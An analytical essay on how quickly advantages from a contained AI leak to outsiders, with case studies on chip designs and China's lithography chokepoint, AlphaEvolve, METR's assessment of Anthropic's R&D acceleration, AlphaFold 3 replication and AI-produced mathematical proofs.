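Only a handful of companies make advanced chips for others, and someone with a stolen design would struggle to get them to make it. One of them, TSMC, sees its customers' designs and would risk its business by knowingly manufacturing a stolen one. Governments can also cut off a chip designer's access to these manufacturers. Huawei, the Chinese technology company that designs the Ascend AI chips, lost access to TSMC in September 2020.

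An established chip designer would probably gain the most from a leak. Its engineers could study the architecture, work out why it was better and use the idea in their own next chip, which TSMC would then make as usual. They could do this without copying any of the shapes in the file. Redesigning the chip is slower than copying it, but the original designer would have trouble proving that anything had leaked.

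Huawei could also use the architecture. It would have to adapt the chip to the older manufacturing process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. It would lose some of the benefit, because a design that relies on very small transistors may be too large or run too hot when made with larger ones. A start-up with no chip engineers, or a criminal group, could do almost nothing with the file.

A well-funded AI could eventually weaken this protection. If outsiders have AI systems that can redo a layout for another factory, the months of engineering may shrink to weeks. But the factory still has to make the chip, which can be slow. *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with around three months for similar processes at TSMC.

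### When the chip is simply for sale

A buyer can use a chip without knowing how to design or manufacture it. If a contained AI designs a chip that does three times as much computing per dollar, and the operator sells it to everyone, building advanced AI becomes cheaper for every customer as soon as the chips arrive. In the invented example using Pilz and colleagues' model, the starting cost of Capability X would drop from $500 million to about $167 million.

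Large companies might gain first, because they can order most of the early production in advance. Smaller developers can rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider, or buy used ones when the large companies upgrade. Google long kept TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out. In October 2025 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to use up to a million of them, which gave it the benefit of AlphaChip's layouts without seeing the layouts themselves.

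Sales can therefore spread capability much faster than leaks, but they are easier to control, because the seller can refuse a customer and a government can forbid the sale. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Nvidia's H200 was far better for training AI than any other chip available in China. Researchers at DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, to be about 60% as good as the H100, a similar Nvidia chip with slower memory. So one approved shipment could give a Chinese developer better chips than domestic industry had managed to produce.

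Renting out chips gives the operator even more control than selling them, because the operator can cut off a customer later. After a sale, it has to rely on the buyer not to resell the chip. Neither arrangement does much to limit what a customer builds in the meantime, unless somebody monitors the training runs.

### China and the lithography machines

China is a good test of how long a manufacturing chokepoint holds, because it has a large chip industry, enormous state funding and a strong reason to become independent of foreign suppliers. Its main obstacle is lithography.

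Modern chip factories use two kinds of advanced lithography machine. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and can print smaller features. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and also sells almost all immersion DUV machines. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

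In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer, and China has not received one since. It could still import many DUV machines, which Chinese factories have used to make "7 nm" chips by printing a layer in several passes. TSMC reached that generation of manufacturing in 2018 and is now at 2 nm. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Chinese 7 nm chips, which reports sometimes treated as a domestic breakthrough, depended on ASML machines that China had stockpiled.

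The controls also had gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* describes rules that barred particular Chinese companies from buying some DUV machines but let others in China buy them. The report also found that companies replacing the restricted ones could keep buying American tools until the US government listed them too.

China has started to make its own immersion machines. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has begun mass production. The planned output is small, at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. China also finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when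 Reuters reported on it that December. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed another EUV light source, and InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026) reports that its makers expect mass production in three to five years.

An EUV machine needs more than a light source, and it is useful only if a factory can run it reliably all day. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS thinks China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten.

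The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* is even more cautious about DUV. It forecasts when factories will use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production, which comes after building them. It adds the time ASML or the whole industry needed for each stage to the date when China reached a comparable point. For example, the industry took 23 years to go from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to 5 nm chips in 2020. If China's effort began in 2015, it would reach 5 nm chips in 2038 at the same pace.

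| Milestone in China | Using the industry's pace | Using ASML's later machines |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with Chinese DUV machines | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These dates assume that a follower takes as long as the pioneer, although the forecasters list reasons why it may not. ASML tried xenon as a source of EUV light before switching to tin droplets, and China can skip that step. The forecasters also expect AI to help with software and simulation. But China's suppliers are less experienced, and its domestic machines have had little testing in real factories because its chipmakers have preferred ASML's whenever they could get them.

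People seem to matter more than documents here, as they did at Los Alamos. Members of the Chinese EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. In a 2021 survey, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as the combination of money, blueprints and machines to inspect. The survey was very small, but its result fits the industry's history.

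Some people in the industry think stricter controls could help China catch up. The proposed MATCH Act, which supporters have attached to the US Senate's defence bill, would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing the ones already there. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, estimates that Chinese factories have 350 of these machines. If ASML withdrew, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the servicing, dismantle the machines and collect performance data that even the factories cannot currently see. The engineer argues that ASML uses this data to improve each new machine.

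In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article for a Chinese state newspaper, Zhang (2026) reported that ASML's chief financial officer had also warned that the Act would speed up Chinese development. ASML has an obvious interest in making this claim, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Still, as the engineer's argument shows, a company can keep knowledge from spreading by selling a machine but keeping the servicing and the data to itself. The operator of a contained AI could do much the same by renting out its chips.

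The chokepoint has already limited China's supply of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and with only Chinese-made HBM, the figure could stay around 1% until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

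ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does. That shows demand for domestic chips, but Nvidia is easy to outsell there, since its chief executive has said its share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

The chokepoint makes computing scarce and expensive, but it has set Chinese AI itself back by less than three or four years. InternetUA reports a view it associates with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China trails the United States by only about half a year. Chinese developers were able to buy foreign chips for years, and they can also use less efficient chips in larger numbers or find algorithms that need fewer of them.

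### Separate lags for files, chips and factories

These cases suggest very different leak lags for the three things that an outsider might want. The ranges are rough, and the first one rests partly on a guess that adapting a design takes about a year:

| What the outsider gets | Time until it helps | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The design file | About 2 years, sometimes 3 | Chip companies with access to an advanced factory |
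| The finished chip | Weeks or months after it goes on sale | Any permitted buyer or renter |
| The ability to manufacture it | 15 to 25 years without the leaders' help | A large state or a company with similar backing |

Adapting the design file takes a year and production at SMIC takes eight months, for a total of 20 months, and a first version often has faults that need another round. Texas Instruments and Sony also took two or three years, even though their products were easier to make and the inventor helped them. A company that has the file but no factory has to wait out the manufacturing lag unless it finds a willing manufacturer.

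The manufacturing range comes from comparing the forecasts for China with the dates when TSMC reached the same milestones, 2018 for 7 nm with DUV and 2020 for 5 nm with EUV. It could be too long if China is faster than ASML was. The range also depends on ASML's optics and suppliers remaining a chokepoint. A contained AI could greatly shorten the lag if it found a simpler way to print small features without them and the method got out. An operator that wanted to preserve the chokepoint would therefore have more reason to withhold new manufacturing methods than new chip designs.

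## Algorithms found by AI: AlphaEvolve and training efficiency

A developer that learns of a better algorithm can use it on the chips it already owns. If a contained AI finds a way to train AI with less computing power, secrecy is almost the only way its operator can stop the method from spreading. Google has been in roughly this position since at least 2024. Its AlphaEvolve system has found faster algorithms for Google's data centres and AI training. The company has published some of them, kept others secret and eventually sold access to the system.

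### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system, which uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs by trial and error. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. An expert first gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a test that scores any program automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

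1. It picks some high-scoring programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language models suggest changes to them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
4. The best programs go into the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety in the database, for example by retaining programs of different lengths. Otherwise it might only refine one mediocre idea.

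AlphaEvolve can work even if most of its suggested changes are useless, because the evaluator discards those. But it works only where a computer can score an answer quickly and reliably. Training efficiency suits it well, since a program can time how long a calculation takes. A test that scores a plan for a new kind of AI would be much harder to write.

### What Google published and what it kept

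The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method, from 1969, takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. A large matrix can be cut into 4×4 blocks, each of which is cut again, so the saving repeats at every level. The number of multiplications for an $n \times n$ matrix then grows as

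$$n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.792}$$

instead of Strassen's $n^{2.807}$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, that is about 12% fewer.

Google published this method in full, and anyone can check it. It probably did little for rival AI developers, who mostly use the ordinary method because their chips are built for it. The results that helped Google's own business were harder for outsiders to use:

| Result from 2025 | Gain | What outsiders got |
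|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 complex matrices | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | The complete method |
| Assigning jobs to computers in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | A short formula tuned to Google's workload |
| A kernel used in training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | A description and the figures |
| A circuit in a future TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | A description, and later the chip |

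A kernel is a small routine that a program runs repeatedly. This one splits a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. A rival that had Google's code but used different chips and a different model would probably have had to tune it again. Saving 1% on a $100 million training run also saves only $1 million. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, said in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* that the system had had "substantial impact". That is plausible for a company of Google's size, but savings this small hardly change who can afford to build an advanced AI.

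The scheduling formula had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year before the announcement. Rivals had no product to take apart, so they had little chance of noticing it.

Google DeepMind reported larger results in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the first announcement. The company said the system had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), which had previously taken people months. The system also cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to disk.

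Google also opened AlphaEvolve to other companies, announcing a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and making it generally available in July 2026. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models while improving the model's quality. The software company Schrödinger made its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and run. Substrate, a chip manufacturing start-up, made its lithography simulations several times faster, which could eventually affect the chipmaking chokepoint that has held China back.

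Klarna's gain was far bigger than the 1% Google got for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years on Gemini's code, which left less room for improvement than in Klarna's. If this is typical, an operator that lets outsiders use its AI on their own problems will help ordinary companies more than one would expect from the operator's own training gains. An AI offered this way is no longer contained in the sense used here, although the operator can still refuse a customer.

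Much of what Google published in full was mathematics that does not help a competitor train a better model. For example, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find structures that improve proofs about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems.

### How soon outsiders built their own versions

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but it explained the procedure well enough for others to rebuild it. OpenEvolve, a free version, appeared the same month. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names two more, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (October 2025) describes DeepEvolve, which already went beyond copying AlphaEvolve by combining its procedure with automated research.

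*CodeEvolve* (2025), from the same month, describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. CodeEvolve did well for its cost with open-weight models, and it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget.

So outsiders had a working copy within weeks of the announcement and a fairly competitive one after five months. They could build on FunSearch, a simpler system of the same kind that DeepMind had published in 2023, and anyone could rent a capable language model. Like the physicists of the Nth Country Experiment, they knew that a solution existed, and they also knew what scores AlphaEvolve had reached on these problems.

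The leak lag, however, starts when Google got the result. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula was in use by spring 2024 at the latest. Outsiders therefore waited at least a year for a copy of the system and about a year and a half for a good one, and most of that time passed before Google disclosed anything.

The open versions can't reproduce Google's internal results. Outsiders would need records of Google's workload to test candidates for the scheduling formula, and the TPU's design files to find the circuit. But they can use the open versions to look for improvements to their own systems, and OpenEvolve has produced GPU kernels that run faster than ones written by experts. An operator that explains how its AI found a faster kernel may help others find many more improvements than if it published the kernel alone.

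Some of the skill is tacit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out how to specify their problems. They often discovered a hidden constraint only after seeing the first results, and had to change the scoring to steer the system towards valid solutions. A newcomer who downloads an open version still has to do this work. AI may also shorten it, since projects such as Paper2Code, which the DeepEvolve paper cites, already use AI to turn machine-learning papers into working programs.

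### How fast algorithms reduce the cost of training

AlphaEvolve's savings are a small part of algorithmic progress, most of which has come from people. The standard historical estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, an AI that costs $100 million in computation to train would cost $12.5 million two years later, even if chips did not improve.

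Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Epoch AI's figures imply that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computation each model needed to perform equally well. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9. This was less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Adding innovations that other researchers had measured still gave a total factor of less than 100.

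The researchers found most of the missing gain by training larger models. Until 2017, leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Developers then switched to the transformer, which can process many words at once. In the small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the computing budgets of 2017, it would have needed an estimated 77 times as much.

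The other big change was in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 study had recommended too little text, and a 2022 study corrected it, which helped large models a lot but small ones little. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain by 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the correction a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

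These totals are extrapolations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, and a trend among tiny models may change well before that size. Epoch AI had also looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. But it fitted a formula to historical models, and the computing budgets of notable models had grown about fourfold a year. That makes it hard to tell whether a later model is more efficient because its algorithms are newer or because it is bigger. Gundlach and colleagues varied size and algorithm separately, and they seem to be right that much of the gain depends on scale, even if 88% is too precise. If so, Epoch AI's eight-month average is a poor guide to what a small developer gained.

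### Who benefits when the gain depends on scale

Suppose an old method needs an amount of computation $C$ to reach some level of performance. A better method needs only

$$\frac{C}{f(C)},$$

where $f(C)$ is the efficiency gain. Most forecasts treat $f$ as a fixed number, but for the transformer it rises with $C$. The figures below are invented. They assume a published method that halves the cost of an AI that used to cost $100,000, with the gain doubling for every tenfold increase in the old cost.

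| Old cost of the AI | Efficiency gain | New cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | $50,000 |
| $1 million | 4 | $250,000 |
| $10 million | 8 | $1.25 million |
| $100 million | 16 | $6.25 million |

A developer with $50,000 now gets an AI that used to cost twice as much, while a developer with $6.25 million gets one that used to cost 16 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller developers.

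That is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous capability that used to cost $100 million would now cost $6.25 million. This greatly widens access to capabilities that were expensive, but to well-funded followers rather than hobbyists. An experiment on a small model would also have badly underestimated how far the cost barrier fell.

Some algorithms may be no use at all until a developer has enough computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $T$ is the computation used in training and capability is

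$$\min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but if $T$ then rises to 20, capability reaches 400, instead of the 200 it would have reached with the old algorithms. If AI development works this way, smaller developers could have no use for a contained AI's published algorithm for years, until cheaper chips, perhaps from the same AI, suddenly made it valuable.

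Another explanation in the same paper for the pattern is that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If so, a developer who could not get more chips would look for a different kind of algorithm and might find one. Chinese companies under export controls have a reason to look, and anyone with a copy of OpenEvolve can automate part of the search.

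### METR's look inside Anthropic

The newest evidence on the pace of progress comes from inside Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models. The company gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, and they also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

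The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might look slower than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Tasks with clear answers are also easier to measure than most real work.

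METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly what this means for algorithms. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If $g_A$ and $g_T$ are their growth rates, and total progress doubles while $g_T$ stays the same, then algorithms must now improve at the rate

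$$2(g_A + g_T) - g_T = 2g_A + g_T.$$

If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would now be improving three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If Anthropic had started from Epoch AI's historical average, the computation it needs for a given capability would now be halving every three or four months instead of every eight. This estimate is very rough because Epoch AI's average comes from many companies' models. It also covers only Anthropic's private progress. Other developers benefit only once they learn the methods or find them independently.

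They may also lack the resources to keep up that pace themselves. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, since they also have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up this much would buy more computing power for experiments too. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

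$$L^{0.55} R^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, including work done by AI, and $R$ is computing power for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. On his account, a rival that obtained all of Anthropic's methods but few extra chips would still make new discoveries much more slowly.

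### A description that Anthropic considered too useful

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

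METR did not plan to publish code or a recipe for training Claude. Anthropic apparently thought that a description of its progress, including some of the numbers, would help competitors. This is plausible for the same reason as in Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal. A rival that saw from the numbers that one stage of training was improving unusually fast would know where to put its own researchers.

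This is only Anthropic's opinion, though, and nobody outside the company can test it without the redacted text. Rivals may already have known much of what Anthropic removed. The company also had a commercial reason to be cautious. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic would have redacted much the same passages whether it was protecting its lead or worried about reckless competitors. Even if the descriptions would have helped, the redactions don't show by how much, or whether they would have helped a small developer at all.

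They also don't show that secrecy will work for long. METR's staff and many Anthropic employees saw the evidence, and some of those employees will eventually work elsewhere. But secrecy does seem to have hidden the acceleration for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have argued that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace. The trend became clear only when the unreleased models were included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

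Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses figures for the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Rivals can see from these figures how heavily Anthropic relies on AI and may decide to do the same, but they still have to find the better algorithms themselves.

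## Scientific results: AlphaFold and machine-made proofs

The material Anthropic cut from METR's report was about Anthropic's research methods. A protein structure or a mathematical proof contains no such information, so an operator that releases only scientific results might expect to give away very little about its AI. How much it gives away depends mostly on what it publishes alongside the results and on whether outsiders can train their own AI on the results.

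### How outsiders rebuilt AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 could often predict the shape of a single chain about as accurately as experiments could measure it. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules.

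DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without publishing the code, so other scientists could use it only through a website. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes a protest letter whose writers were "disappointed with the lack of code". More than 1,000 scientists signed it, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Within days, DeepMind promised to give academics the model within six months, and it released the code on 11 November. Goddard (2024) wrote in a mailing-list post, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that users had to apply for the model's parameters, which took two or three days, and could use them only for non-commercial work.

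Other groups had not waited. By the day of the release, several companies had already built open tools based on AlphaFold 3, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of a *Nature* news story. These are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | DeepMind reports results from an early version |
| May 2024 | DeepMind publishes the paper and opens the website |
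| September 2024 | The start-up Chai Discovery releases Chai-1, a similar model |
| 11 November 2024 | DeepMind releases the code |
| 19 November 2024 | A group led from MIT describes Boltz-1, which anyone may use commercially |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2 adds predictions of how tightly a drug binds to its target |

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues started by rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to its paper, which describes the model's parts in detail (*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, 2025). They finished only eight days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, so the code can't have helped them much. Most of their data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories, and they used the same cut-off date as DeepMind, September 2021.

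They also departed from the description where they thought it was wrong. For example, one part of the design seemed to lack a residual connection, a shortcut that makes a deep network easier to train, so they added one. A team with no experience training such networks would probably have copied the published design.

Boltz-1, the copy, took far fewer resources to develop than AlphaFold 3. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 38 million in total. Boltz-1 took 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or just under 9 million, and needed about a quarter of the computing time. Its paper has 13 authors, compared with nearly 50 for AlphaFold 3. Author lists are a poor measure of effort, but DeepMind's team had to find the design and presumably tried many versions that failed.

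Outsiders had also had some practice at reproducing DeepMind's work. DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 without the program that trained it, and a project called OpenFold had rebuilt that program. By April 2024, *ScaleFold* (2024) had cut the initial training of AlphaFold 2 to ten hours of elapsed time. A group can shorten elapsed time by using more chips, so training had not necessarily become much cheaper. But the result shows how well outsiders understood AlphaFold 2 just before AlphaFold 3 appeared.

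Wohlwend and colleagues found Boltz-1 about as accurate as the leading commercial models on their own test of 593 structures and on other benchmarks. Later comparisons put AlphaFold 3 ahead. In July 2026, *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* described Boltz-2 as better than Boltz-1 but slightly below AlphaFold 3. A June 2026 review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 correctly fitted antibodies to their targets 47.9% of the time, well ahead of the other models. *Boltz-2*, however, presented its binding predictions as a feature that went beyond AlphaFold 3.

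So outsiders had a similar model four months after the paper, or about ten months after DeepMind first reported results, and two years later they had not quite matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy. This is only weak evidence that scientific results allow others to rebuild the AI that produced them, because people rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from the detailed description DeepMind had published. Someone with access only to the website would have known how accurate the model was but would have had to work out the design themselves.

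The operator of a contained AI could withhold the description. But scientists expect to be able to test each other's claims, so the operator would then face complaints like those of 2024, which DeepMind gave in to within days.

### Predicted structures as training data

An AI learns to predict protein structures by comparing its guesses with measured structures, but nobody has measured the structures of most proteins. For the rest, a developer can use another AI's predictions. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a public database of AlphaFold 2's predictions in July 2021, and a year later it held more than 200 million structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured.

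Other groups soon trained models on AlphaFold 2's output. Researchers at Meta and Berkeley ran AlphaFold 2 on 12 million protein sequences and used the results to train a model that predicts a sequence from a desired shape. A Chinese group trained SaProt, a general protein model, on about 40 million structures from the public database.

Boltz-1 was also trained partly on predicted structures. For the first 53,000 of its 68,000 training steps, Wohlwend and colleagues drew half the examples from the Protein Data Bank and half from about 270,000 predictions that OpenFold had published, so predictions made up about 39% of all training examples. The last 15,000 steps used only measured structures, probably to keep the finished model from repeating the older model's mistakes.

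In this case, AlphaFold 2's predicted structures helped people build other AIs, and nobody had to learn anything about AlphaFold 2's design from them. The structures were useful because there were a very large number of them, each paired with its sequence, whereas a single one would have been almost useless for this purpose.

DeepMind let anyone reuse the AlphaFold 2 database, even commercially, as long as they gave credit. Its terms for AlphaFold 3 are much stricter. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* reports that only non-commercial organisations may use the parameters and the output, and the terms also forbid training a similar structure-prediction model on that output. These terms have lasted, and *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, a study of how AlphaFold 3 runs on different chips, still cited the version of 9 November 2024 in November 2026.

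It is hard to tell whether the ban has stopped anyone, because a predicted structure is a list of atomic positions and an outsider would struggle to prove that a competitor's model was trained on it. The ban also mattered little for Boltz-1, because it did not cover predictions from the earlier AlphaFold 2, which the developers could use without breaking any rule. An operator relying on such terms would have to attach them to its first large release, and even then they would restrain only people who respect contracts.

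### Proofs from unreleased models

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of famous problems, produced by models that outsiders could not use. These are probably the closest examples so far of scientific results being released from a contained AI.

Anthropic's best-known result concerns the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a flat piece of the space that the rule never moves points out of. When a globe spins, for example, its axis stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, must have an invariant subspace besides the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample by an internal version of Claude. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*,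 contrasted the paper's five pages with a century of research.

Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself, a little-known website, rebuilt the 3,753 lines of Lean on a PC within four days. Three separate checking programs accepted the proof, and the site confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem. When the site deleted the condition that the subspace be "closed", which makes the statement false, the proof stopped working, as it should have. The mathematician Cătălin Badea had already written a full explanation of the construction.

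Almost anyone with a PC can check the result, and a specialist can understand it. But it would look the same if a person had found it. The steps lead from known mathematics to the counterexample, and nobody can infer from them the size of the model, its training data or Anthropic's training methods. A rival learns only that an AI can do this, which was no longer very surprising by December.

A human reader can learn even less from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that some problems with many simultaneous constraints are extremely hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, along with results on hundreds of other problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who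 had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's central construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

News that the proof existed may have affected other researchers more than its contents did. On 11 September, Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, began receiving messages about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof and might publish it any day. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. They must have been close already, so the rumour probably sped up publication more than discovery.

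### What the companies added to the proofs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and reports that OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

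These few facts are probably more useful to a rival developer than the 722 papers in the release. They suggest that the skill comes from the model itself, and that a company without such a model would gain little by organising thousands of weaker agents into teams. But they don't reveal how OpenAI trained the model or what the training cost.

Records of the model's reasoning could reveal more, because a proof leaves out the failed attempts and how the model chose what to try next. OpenAI's October release included ten summaries of this reasoning, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), from August, came with "reasoning walkthroughs". These are edited accounts, much shorter than the originals. *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that even a shortened version of the reasoning for a geometry result OpenAI announced in May ran to more than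 75,000 words. A rival with enough complete records could train a model to reason in the same way, but ten summaries are far too few.

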